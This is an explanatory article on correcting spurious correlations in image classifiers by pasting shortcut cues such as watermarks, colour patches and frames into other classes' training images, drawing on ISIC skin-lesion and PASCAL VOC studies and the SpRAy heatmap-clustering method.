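# Adding a shortcut cue to other classes to correct spurious correlations in training data

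## What is a shortcut cue, and what does adding it to other classes mean?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes. Its developers collect example pictures, label each with the correct class, and run a training procedure that derives classification rules from them. Sometimes the examples of one class share a feature that has nothing to do with the task, such as a copyright tag on photographs of horses or a coloured sticker next to harmless moles. Researchers call this accidental link between a feature and a class a spurious correlation. A classifier trained on such pictures may rely mostly on the tag or sticker rather than the animal or the skin. One of many proposed corrections is to copy the tag or sticker into training pictures of the other classes, leave their labels unchanged, and train again.

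A *cue* is any feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. An *artefact* is a cue that appears as a visible pattern in an image, such as a watermark, ruler, frame or sticker. *Core features* are features that are relevant to the task, such as the shape of a skin lesion when the task is to tell whether it is cancerous. The *affected class* is the class in which the cue occurs naturally, or occurs far more often than in other classes.

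### Why a classifier uses whatever predicts the label

A classifier has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it receives an example and outputs a probability for each class. A formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Training repeats these steps many times over the whole training set. The loss doesn't take into account what a label means, so using any feature that helps separate the classes lowers it, whether that feature is a horse's leg or a line of text in the corner of the image.

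Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified them by position, although it could have used shape, as a person would. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape.

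When several features predict the label, neural networks also tend to favour the ones that are easy to fit. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this "simplicity bias" and note that in images the easy features are often background textures, colour casts or watermarks. They also complain that researchers work on the same problem under different names and seldom cite one another. These names include "shortcut learning" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a Berlin horse that became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) recount in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that it emerged in 1907 that Hans was reading the questioner's body language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he could not answer without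 seeing the questioner's face. Likewise, a Clever Hans classifier gives correct answers as long as the cue is present.

### The tag on the horse photographs

A much-cited case in image classification comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses small regions of an image into summary statistics and passes them to a simple linear model. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that do not, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

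The researchers then computed *heatmaps*, which show how much each part of an input contributed to the model's decision. The network's heatmaps were brightest over the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's heatmaps were brightest over a copyright tag at the bottom left, and the researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the data. They report that nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

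A heatmap is only suggestive evidence, so they also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse. The model had correctly classified a picture of a sports car on a green meadow as not a horse, but when they added the tag, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag from a horse picture left the neural network's output virtually unchanged.

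So not every model uses a cue that is present in its training data. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the Fisher vector design, which divides each image into fixed areas and computes separate features for each, so a tag that usually appears in the same place has features that represent little else. However, the neural network used a different spurious cue. It recognised some aeroplanes by the strips of uniform blue that appeared at the borders when software padded the photographs to a square.

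### Coloured patches in the skin-lesion archive

Misclassifying sports cars does little harm, but the same fault in a medical classifier is more serious. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions, contains an unusually clear example. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 images of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones. Colour calibration charts, visible as elliptical coloured patches, appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones. They used retrieval code from *Interpretations are Useful* by Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), which reports slightly different totals but the same pattern. The archive has since grown, and a query reported in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion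 Classification* (2026) returned 71,035 images, so Nauta's counts don't describe the current archive.

About 11.5% of Nauta's images are malignant. None of the images with a patch are malignant, compared with 19.5% of those without one. A classifier could therefore label every image with a patch "benign", which would cover 41% of the collection with no errors and without using any information about skin.

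Nauta and colleagues took VGG16, a standard network that other researchers had already trained on everyday photographs, and trained only its final layers further (*fine-tuning*) on a random 80% of the images. For an insertion test, they cut coloured patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant images from the remaining 20%. They kept 361 of the 492 malignant test images and discarded the rest because the patch overlapped the lesion, though using all 492 made no significant difference. They ran the classifier on each image with and without the inserted patch. The classifier outputs a probability of malignancy, and they counted 0.4 or more as malignant, a low threshold chosen to catch more cancers.

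The patch changed the predicted probability of malignancy by 0.462 on average. The probability fell in 98.9% of the images, by a mean of 0.466, and in 69.5% it fell far enough to change the prediction from malignant to benign. Nauta and colleagues describe the 69.5% as a share of the images the classifier had initially got right, but their other figures imply that it is a share of all 361. The classifier identified 88.6% of the malignant images (about 320) before the patch was inserted and 19.1% (about 69) afterward, so it missed roughly 251 of the 320 it had previously identified, or nearly four in five.

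The large drops did not occur when the researchers filled the same areas with artificial skin, using a program that reconstructs missing parts of an image. This suggests that the patches did not cause the drops simply by covering skin that mattered. Some of the effect may still come from the unfamiliar combination, since the classifier's training data contained no patches beside malignant lesions. A second classifier, which Nauta and colleagues trained after painting over every patch in the training data, still flipped on 33.5% of the images. The learned shortcut probably accounts for much of the 69.5%, but not necessarily all of it.

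### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the fault

Developers normally check a classifier on a test set, a portion of the data held back from training. Because they draw it at random, the test set resembles the training set, including its accidental patterns. Nauta's test set must have contained around 1,800 benign images with patches and no malignant images with patches, because the archive has none. A classifier that relies on the shortcut therefore gets the benign images with patches right, and is never tested on the malignant images with patches that it would get wrong.

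The results for separate groups of test images make this visible:

| Test images | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| All benign | 0.750 |
| Benign, with a patch | 0.999 |
| Benign, without a patch | 0.537 |
| Benign, patch painted over | 0.788 |
| Malignant, as photographed | 0.886 |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 0.191 |

A developer who saw only the overall figure of 0.750 would not know that it averages near-perfect results on one kind of benign image with results little better than chance on the other. The patches do not explain the whole gap. When the researchers painted over them, the classifier still got 78.8% of those images right, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches may tend to accompany lesions that are more obviously benign.

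More test images from the same source would not help, since they would carry the same correlation. Delzer and Bender point out that, in general, average accuracy on such data overestimates how well a model will do elsewhere. Many researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and cue the model handles worst. In the ISIC case, the combination that matters is a malignant lesion with a patch, and the archive has no such images to test on unless someone makes them by pasting patches in. They can still occur outside the archive, since a clinic may well photograph a lesion next to a colour chart before anyone knows the diagnosis.

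### The repair

This suggests a correction called *counter-bias augmentation*, which adds the cue to training examples of other classes, without changing their labels, so that the cue no longer predicts the affected class. The method has four steps.

1. Find the cue. Someone inspects the data or the model's heatmaps and counts how often a suspect feature occurs in each class.
2. Isolate it, so that it can be reproduced on its own. For an artefact this usually means a mask, a black-and-white image that marks which pixels belong to it. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, drew or generated such masks for a 25,331-image ISIC collection and found 9,187 cases of darkened borders, 3,445 rulers and 621 ink marks.
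3. Add it to examples of the other classes and keep their labels. A malignant lesion with a pasted patch is still labelled malignant.
4. Train again, either from the beginning or by fine-tuning the existing model.

The share of a class's training examples that receive the cue is the *paste rate*. Matching the 46% of benign ISIC images that have a patch would require pasting patches into about 1,165 of the 2,506 malignant images. Anders and colleagues published a version of the method as Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (*A-ClArC*). For classification, they propose this kind of balancing, with an equal number of examples containing the artefact in each class. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) instead insert the artefact into training images with a fixed probability.

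Two research groups argue that adding the unwanted pattern to more of the data is easier than removing it. Anders and colleagues point out that an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath, so nobody can recover the original picture, whereas stamping the watermark on a clean picture is easy. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues note that trying to erase hair or reflections from skin images can leave traces that become new artefacts.

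The pictures must keep their original labels when the cue is added. If an attacker adds a pattern to pictures of several classes and relabels them all as one target class, the pattern then triggers that class whatever else the picture shows. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The pasting looks much the same in both cases, so whether it strengthens or weakens the cue depends on the labels.

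### Pasting to test and pasting to train

Nauta's insertion test and the third step of the repair both put a patch next to a malignant lesion, and it is easy to confuse them. Anders and colleagues give a notation that keeps them apart. Let *f* be the classifier and let *h* be the *artefact model*, the function that turns an example without the cue into one with it. The sensitivity of the classifier to the cue is then

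$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

where *X*⁻ is a set of examples without the cue. In words: paste the cue into each example, record how far the output moves, and take the average. The parameters of *f* stay fixed. Nauta's figure of 0.462 is this quantity for the 361 malignant images, with the probability of malignancy as the output. In the repair, by contrast, the pasted example *h*(*x*) enters the training set together with the original label of *x*, and the training procedure changes the parameters of *f* in response. A test of this sort diagnoses a model and leaves it exactly as faulty as before.

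Studies that train with pasted cues often test with them too, to check whether the training worked. The usual check is a *fully pasted test*, in which every test example receives the cue. If training and testing used the same few cue images, a good result might mean only that the classifier had learned to ignore those particular images. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues therefore use separate sets. For skin images, they train with six black frames and evaluate with five others. For face images, they train with 30 pairs of glasses and evaluate with eight others. An earlier insertion test, in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020), used frames and rulers, which occur naturally in the skin datasets, and added red circles, which do not, as a control.

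Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues count how many predictions switch class when they add the cue. They note that this count measures how much the cue influences predictions, not whether the predictions are correct. For example, a classifier that labelled every lesion benign would never switch, but it would miss every cancer.

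## Why does spreading the cue across classes remove its value to the model?

A coloured patch beside a mole helps a classifier only if patches are more common in one class than in the other. Counter-bias augmentation adds patches to the class that has fewer, to even out how common they are. A short calculation shows how many patches to add and when adding them will not work.

### The evidence in a cue

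Take two classes, A and B. Before anyone looks at a picture, the odds that it belongs to A rather than B are simply the ratio of the class sizes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds, gives the odds once the cue is visible:

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid \text{cue})}{P(B\mid \text{cue})} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid A)}{P(\text{cue}\mid B)}$$

The last term is the evidence from the cue. *P*(cue | A) is the share of class A's examples that contain the cue, and *P*(cue | B) is the same share for class B. In the ISIC archive, no malignant image has a patch, so the ratio of the benign share to the malignant share is infinite, and nothing about the lesion can outweigh a patch. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the cue doesn't change the odds.

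A missing cue is also evidence, and its term is the logarithm of [1 − *P*(cue | A)] / [1 − *P*(cue | B)]. This term is also zero when the cue is equally common in both classes.

Training pushes a classifier towards the same answer, although the classifier does not carry out this calculation explicitly. The loss is lowest when the probability it predicts for a class, given a kind of picture, equals that class's share of such pictures in the training data. If that share is the same with and without the cue, the classifier with the lowest loss ignores the cue. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cows and penguins. If both animals are equally likely to appear on grass or snow, features of the background alone do not help predict which animal is in the picture. This result describes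 the best classifier the data allow, and a real network may not reach it.

The evidence term also explains why a shortcut fails outside the training set. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto et al., 2025) defines core features as those whose distribution within each class is the same in training and testing, and spurious features as those whose distribution within a class changes. For example, the share of malignant images with a patch is zero in the archive but could be anything in a clinic.

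### A decision line that tilts and turns back

Anders and colleagues illustrate the repair with logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w^{T}x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

With two features, each example is a point on a plane. The points where the probability is one half form a straight line, and the classifier assigns points on one side to A and those on the other to B.

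In their example, the two classes differ only in height, so training on clean data produces a horizontal line between them. The researchers then give some of the class A points an artefact, which moves those points far to the right. Training on this data produces a tilted line. It still classifies every training point correctly, but a point's horizontal position now affects the result.

For the repair, they use the artefact model *h*(*x*) = *x* + *v*, which shifts a point by a fixed amount *v*. They choose the *v* that brings shifted clean points as close as possible, in average squared distance, to the real artefact points. The solution is a difference of two means:

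$$v = \text{mean}(X_A^{+}) - \text{mean}(X_A^{-})$$

Here *X*_A⁺ is the set of class A points with the artefact and *X*_A⁻ is the set without it. Both means come from class A because if the second had included class B's clean points, *v* would have included some of the difference in height between the classes, which is the core feature. The researchers apply *h* to some of the class B points, keep the label B, and continue training. The line turns back until it resembles the one learned from clean data.

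When the cue appears in both classes, shifted points from the two classes push *w*₁, the weight on horizontal position *x*₁, in opposite directions. The label *y* is 0 for class A and 1 for class B, and a training step changes *w*₁ in proportion to the sum of (*y* − *f*(*x*))·*x*₁ over the examples. Clean points have *x*₁ near zero, so they have little effect on *w*₁. A shifted class A point pushes *w*₁ down, which makes being on the right count towards A, and a shifted class B point pushes it up.

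On the horizontal line, *w*₁ is zero, and training has already set the constant *b* so that classes A and B have the same total error, *E*. If randomly chosen shares *r*_A of class A and *r*_B of class B carry the shift, the net push on *w*₁ is proportional to (*r*_B − *r*_A)·*E*. This is zero when the two rates match, the same condition as from Bayes' rule.

### How many malignant images need a patch?

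Patches appear in 46.5% of the benign images that Nauta and colleagues retrieved, so they must also appear in 46.5% of the malignant images for a patch to stop predicting the class.

There are two ways to give 46.5% of the malignant images a patch. One is to replace 1,165 of the 2,506 originals with versions that have a patch pasted in, which leaves the class sizes unchanged. The other is to keep every original and add pasted copies. This takes more pasted images because each copy enlarges the class. Adding 2,178 copies brings the total to 4,684 malignant images.

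As a side effect, adding copies raises the share of malignant images in the data from 11.5% to 19.5%, which multiplies the odds of malignancy for every picture by 1.87. A lesion that would have scored 0.30 now scores about 0.44 and crosses Nauta's threshold of 0.4. A developer can avoid this by giving each malignant example proportionally less weight in the loss.

Anders and colleagues advise having the same number of images with the cue in each class, which gives equal rates only if the classes are the same size. In the ISIC data, this would require 8,973 malignant images with patches to match the benign class, but there are only 2,506 malignant images. The table shows the result of pasting a patch into all 2,506, and of reusing images to reach 8,973.

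| Change to the malignant images | Malignant images with a patch | Malignant share of images with a patch | Malignant share of images without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 2,506 | 0% | 19.5% |
| Replace 1,165 | 1,165 of 2,506 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Add 2,178 copies | 2,178 of 4,684 | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Replace all 2,506 | 2,506 of 2,506 | 21.8% | 0% |
| Add 8,973 copies | 8,973 of 11,479 | 50.0% | 19.5% |

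Replacing all 2,506 malignant images with patched copies reverses the shortcut. A patch then nearly doubles the chance of malignancy, from the base rate of 11.5% to 21.8%, and every image without a patch is benign. A classifier trained on this data could miss every cancer photographed without a patch, which may be worse than the original fault. Adding 8,973 patched malignant copies instead gives both classes the same number of patched images, but a patch is still evidence of malignancy, because 78% of malignant images have one and only 46% of benign images do.

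Identical counts work only when the classes are the same size, because only then are equal counts also equal rates. Anders and colleagues matched rates in one of their own experiments, colouring handwritten digits in every class with a probability of 20%. On unbalanced data, developers should do the same rather than follow the written advice to match counts.

### Pasting into every class at the same random rate

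Matching rates requires someone to count how often the cue appears in each class. It is simpler to add the cue to every training example with the same probability *p*, whatever the class. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues do this, as does Anders and colleagues' algorithm for neural networks. However, the class that had the cue more often at the start still has it more often afterward. If a share *r* of a class has the cue naturally, the share after pasting is *r* + *p*(1 − *r*).

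In the skin images that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues annotated, dark frames appear in 521 of 2,000 malignant images (26.05%) and 104 of 2,001 benign ones (5.20%). The last column below shows the accuracy of guessing "malignant" for every framed image and "benign" for every other image, if the classes were equal in size.

| *p* | Malignant with a frame | Benign with a frame | Ratio | Correct from the frame alone |
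|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.1% | 5.2% | 5.01 | 60.4% |
| 0.25 | 44.5% | 28.9% | 1.54 | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 52.6% | 1.20 | 55.2% |
| 0.75 | 81.5% | 76.3% | 1.07 | 52.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 50.0% |

At *p* = 0.5 the ratio falls from 5.0 to about 1.2, which removes most of the evidence a frame provides. The last column falls more slowly because the advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, so half of it remains.

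Random pasting doesn't weaken the evidence from a *missing* frame. It removes the same fraction of unframed images from both classes, so the ratio between the two classes' shares of unframed images stays at 0.78 for every *p* below 1. A classifier can gain less from this evidence as unframed images become rarer, but the best possible classifier would still treat a missing frame as slight evidence that a lesion is benign.

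Pasting into one class is more exact if the aim is to remove the evidence completely. Adding frames to 417 of the unframed benign images would give that class 521 framed images, the same as the other class. Because the two classes are almost the same size, the ratio would be 1. This method takes fewer pasted images but requires knowing how many images in each class already have frames.

### When every training image has the cue

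When *p* = 1, every example contains the cue, so it cannot help the model separate classes. For tasks other than classification, Anders and colleagues suggest the general approach of transforming the examples so that either all or none contain the artefact. They prefer adding it to all of them, because adding is easier than removing.

However, a model that only sees pictures with the cue isn't trained to handle pictures without it. In the logistic regression example, if every point has the same horizontal shift *s*, then *w*₁ and *b* affect the output only through the total *w*₁*s* + *b*. A model with *w*₁*s* = −3 and *b* = 3 therefore gives the same training predictions as one with both at zero. On a clean point, the −3 disappears but the 3 stays, so a probability that should be 0.50 becomes 0.95. Fine-tuning could therefore leave a model as sensitive to the artefact as before, with a new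 constant that cancels the artefact's effect on the training data.

Two things make this less likely in practice. The loss that Anders and colleagues use penalises large weights but not *b*, which favours the solution with no weight on the artefact. And Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues scale and rotate their frames at random, so at *p* = 1 every picture has a frame, but the frame's appearance varies. After training at *p* = 1, all three of their networks changed their predictions less often when a frame was added than they did after training with no pasting. Still, a lower *p* avoids the problem by showing the model pictures both with and without the cue.

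### Does a pasted cue count as the same cue?

These calculations assume that the model can't distinguish pasted cues from natural ones. If it can, natural frames are still five times as common in malignant images, and the pasted frames are a separate, irrelevant pattern.

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state the requirement formally. They treat a picture as the output of a process *f_X* that combines features due to the setting, *h_d*, with features due to the class, *h_y*. Editing the finished picture should give the same result as changing the setting before taking it:

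$$\text{aug}(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(\text{do}(h_d), h_y)$$

Here "aug" is the edit, and "do" means deliberately setting a feature to a new value. For a skin image, pasting in a patch with software should produce the same picture as photographing the lesion with a real patch stuck next to it. The features caused by the class, such as the lesion's shape, must not change.

Ilse and colleagues admit that developers usually cannot check this. An edit may change only some of the features that come with the setting. For example, if real patches cast a shadow and pasted ones don't, the shadow remains a cue. An edit may also damage features that matter, but Ilse and colleagues argue that it can still be worthwhile if weakening the false link helps more than the damage hurts.

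### Equal rates overall, unequal rates within a class

A classifier uses the cue together with the lesion's appearance, so the cue's rates in each class need to match among lesions that look alike. Matching the rates across whole classes does not guarantee this. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tend to accompany lesions that are more obviously benign. Suppose half of all benign lesions look harmless and half look ambiguous, and patches appear with 60% of the harmless-looking ones and 20% of the ambiguous ones. The overall benign rate is then 40%, and a developer matches it by pasting patches into a random 40% of malignant images.

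| Appearance of the lesion | Benign with a patch | Malignant with a patch | Evidence in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 for benign |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 40% | 2 to 1 for malignant |
| All | 40% | 40% | None |

The patch appears at exactly the same overall rate in each class, yet it is informative for every lesion. To remove that information, the developer would have to match the rates separately for each kind of lesion, which requires knowing and labelling the core feature in advance.

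Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, work out when matching is enough. They study balancing, which resamples or reweights existing examples until the label and the cue are independent. Pasting differs in that it creates combinations that don't exist yet, such as a malignant lesion with a patch, but it relies on the same independence. They prove that two conditions together are sufficient, though not strictly necessary:

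- Within each class, the core features are unrelated to the cue.
- Everything else in the picture depends only on whether the cue is present, with no further link to the label or the core features.

The invented patch example breaks the first condition. Schrouff and colleagues show cases where the second fails, using handwritten digits. Their models had to tell whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5, and the cue was a band of red or blue noise at the top of the image. They tested each model on images in which the cue was unrelated to the label.

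| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the label | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, but with a second cue | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but with colour that also depends on the label | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well in the simple case. But the researchers balanced only the first cue, so the model could still use the second as a shortcut, a green cross at the top left or top right that was also linked to the label. Pasting has the same weakness, because adding patches to malignant images still leaves rulers as a possible shortcut.

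In the last row, the researchers perfectly balanced a hidden factor with two values, but the colour depended on both that factor and the label. One colour appeared only when both were zero, so it still identified one class with certainty. The model got essentially every image in its worst group wrong. The visible pattern, here the colour, has to appear at the same rate in each class, and balancing a hidden factor behind it doesn't guarantee that.

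Puli and colleagues give a similar warning about features that mix the cue with the label. In a simple example, one measurement equals the label minus the cue and another equals the label plus the cue, each with some random noise. Adding them cancels the cue. But if one measurement is less noisy, the best predictor gives it more weight, and part of the cue remains in the prediction even when cue and label are independent. If the link between them later changes, this model can do worse than one that doesn't use the input at all. A sticker next to a mole probably causes little mixing because it occupies its own pixels. A colour cast over the whole photograph is a harder case because it also changes the lesion's colour.

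### When the label really depends on the feature

The probability calculation uses only counts, which cannot show whether a feature is irrelevant. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will be more common in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Adding "pizza" to negative reviews would therefore be a sensible repair, but adding "amazing" to them without changing the label would teach the classifier something false.

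Eisenstein also shows that the reverse can happen. Suppose that "is" and "isn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, and so are "delicious" and "disappointing". Each word alone then provides no evidence, but "isn't delicious" and "isn't disappointing" have opposite meanings. A classifier should still use both words in each phrase, and a log ratio of zero would not prevent this. He concludes that a useful definition of spurious correlation requires knowledge of the subject.

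This problem may be common in text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most correlated features in language tasks affect the label to some extent, so a model should not ignore them completely. It also cites Schwartz and Stanovsky's warning that balancing one feature may skew others.

Images require the same judgement. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues found rulers in 29.3% of malignant images and 21.1% of benign ones, and recognizing that a ruler is not a symptom takes some knowledge of dermatology. Irregular borders would also be more common in malignant images. If a developer copied them onto benign moles until the rates matched, an irregular border would no longer be evidence of malignancy, just as with a patch, and the classifier would lose a real sign of cancer.

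## How is an artefact found, cut out and pasted into other images?

Someone first has to find the artefact, such as a sticker. A person can look through the images and count how often it appears, or a program can group the model's heatmaps and flag suspicious groups. The developer then cuts the artefact out and pastes copies into images from other classes, placing them where they look natural and don't hide anything important.

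### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral Relevance Analysis (*SpRAy*), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps of one class into groups. If a classifier recognises most garbage trucks by their bodywork but some by a watermark, the heatmaps will be bright in different places, and the watermarked pictures should end up in the same group. A person then only needs to look at a few pictures from each group. Anders and colleagues extended the method to also rank classes by how suspicious they look.

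The analysis starts with a heatmap for every picture in the class. Anders and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back to the pixels, one layer at a time. In its basic form, each unit *j* divides its share of the score, *R_j*, among the units *i* in the layer below, in proportion to *z_ij*, the amount each contributed to *j*:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

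The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to the output.

The program then compares the heatmaps in pairs. In the version that Delzer and Bender describe, the similarity of heatmaps *h_i* and *h_j* is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity value is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by σ. The program keeps the value only for each heatmap's nearest neighbours and sets the rest to zero. The result is a graph in which each point is a heatmap and lines join similar ones.

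To find groups in the graph, the program gives each heatmap a short list of coordinates. It puts the similarities in a matrix *S* and each heatmap's total similarity on the diagonal of a matrix *D*. It then computes the eigenvectors of *I* − *D*⁻¹*S* with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each heatmap's entries in them as its coordinates. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) If the graph consists of two groups with no lines between them, the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are constant within each group, so the coordinates they give put each group at a single point, whereas groups of real heatmaps are more spread out.

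The program divides these points into groups with a standard clustering algorithm and repeats this for several numbers of groups. It gives each division a separability score, which is high when the groups are far apart compared with the spread within them. The average of these scores is τ, the score for the class.

Finally, a person looks at a two-dimensional map of the points and inspects the isolated clusters. Anders and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The images in one isolated cluster of garbage trucks all had the same watermark. Some cartons had Chinese characters across the middle. Another cluster showed stoles on mannequins, and the heatmaps were brightest on the mannequins' heads. The "laptop" class had a very high score because it contained many near-copies of one image.

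### How far to trust the score

Anders and colleagues first tested SpRAy on handwritten digits, where they knew the artefact in advance. They trained ten networks, each on data in which about 20% of one digit's images had a distinctive colour. They then measured accuracy on test images that all had that colour. Five networks scored below 30% and had a high τ. However, the network for the digit 8 often mistook coloured digits for 8s although its τ was close to zero, so SpRAy would have missed the problem.

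On ImageNet, they ranked the classes by τ and inspected 103 of them: the 20 highest, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. They judged which classes contained a likely artefact from the class descriptions and their own understanding of the pictures. The ranking agreed well with their judgement among the top 20, but was little better than random in the other two groups. Artefacts were rarer in those groups, but some appeared even among the 20 lowest, so a class with a low τ can still contain one.

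A high score doesn't prove that a cluster shows an artefact. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be used to identify them.

Searching the network's internal activations for unusual pictures, as security researchers do to find backdoors, is simpler than using heatmaps but can miss artefacts in correctly labelled pictures. Anders and colleagues tested this search on small photographs to which they had added a patch three pixels square. When they put the patch on pictures from various classes and relabelled them all as aeroplanes, the search identified those pictures perfectly, because a frog labelled as an aeroplane is an outlier. The search did little better than guessing when they instead put the patch on a quarter of the real aeroplanes,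 which still looked like aeroplanes.

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify the images that contained a known cue when there were few exceptions to the shortcut. In the most extreme version, the cue matched the class in 98% of 1,000 images, which left ten exceptions in each class. SpRAy did well on synthetic pictures with light or dark backgrounds. It did worse on photographs of faces, where a bold watermark usually accompanied a smile. It labelled 30 unsmiling faces as having the bold watermark, but only six of them did, and it missed four others that had it. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for four of their nine datasets.

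Automatic clustering almost never worked in these experiments. The researchers got better results by trying many settings and then outlining groups by eye on the two-dimensional map. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could reproduce those results. In one set of tissue images, SpRAy picked out a black bar that happened to appear only with healthy tissue, but missed the colour difference between two hospitals that the researchers were looking for. The bar was also a possible shortcut, so a developer would want to know about it, but would have to keep searching.

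Counter-bias augmentation needs less from SpRAy than this, because a few clear examples are enough to recognise an artefact and cut it out. But the paste rate depends on an accurate count. The 30 marked faces out of 500 unsmiling ones would give a rate of 6%, when the true rate was 2%.

### Counting by hand

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues used a simpler method, inspecting the images by eye. They combined their own annotations with earlier ones to cover about 4,000 skin images. For each artefact, they divided the share of malignant images that contained it by the share of benign images that did.

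| Artefact | Malignant | Benign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 26.1% | 5.2% | 5.01 |
| Other artefacts | 40.9% | 21.3% | 1.92 |
| Ruler | 29.3% | 21.1% | 1.39 |
| Hair | 43.4% | 47.9% | 0.91 |
| None | 13.4% | 26.9% | 0.50 |

Hair is the most common single artefact in the table but one of the least informative, since its ratio is close to 1. The mixed "other" category has a higher ratio than rulers, so it may contain more cues worth counting separately.

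A sample of this size gives fairly precise rates. With only 100 images per class, an artefact with a true rate of 20% could easily turn up in 12% or 28% of them. For larger collections, a program can count the artefacts. The same researchers trained a network to recognise glasses and ran it on 47,009 photographs of faces. It found glasses in 11.2% of the men's pictures and 1.4% of the women's.

Counting an artefact in each class doesn't show how a model uses it. When Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues pasted rulers into test images, most of the predictions that changed went from malignant to benign in all three of their unrepaired networks, even though rulers were more common in the malignant images. A possible reason is that the annotated sample didn't match the training data. Nauta and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect in their own classifier. While testing a program that fills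 areas with artificial skin, they noticed that erasing a ruler sometimes made the predicted probability of malignancy fall sharply. A developer should therefore count artefacts in the actual training set, then run an insertion test on the model itself.

### Masks and opacity

An artefact model for images blends two pictures, one pixel at a time:

$$h(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha z$$

Here *x* is the pixel's value in the clean picture, *z* is its value in the artefact, and α is the artefact's opacity at that pixel. At α = 0 the clean picture is unchanged, and at α = 1 the artefact hides it. Anders and colleagues use α for the artefact's opacity in one formula and for the share of the original picture in another, so anyone copying their formulas needs to check which meaning applies.

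The table gives some examples for a skin pixel with a brightness of 0.70, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Position | *z* | α | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the artefact | any | 0 | 0.70 |
| Inside an opaque dark patch | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| On the patch's softened edge | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Under a faint white watermark | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.79 |

In a colour picture, the same calculation applies separately to red, green and blue.

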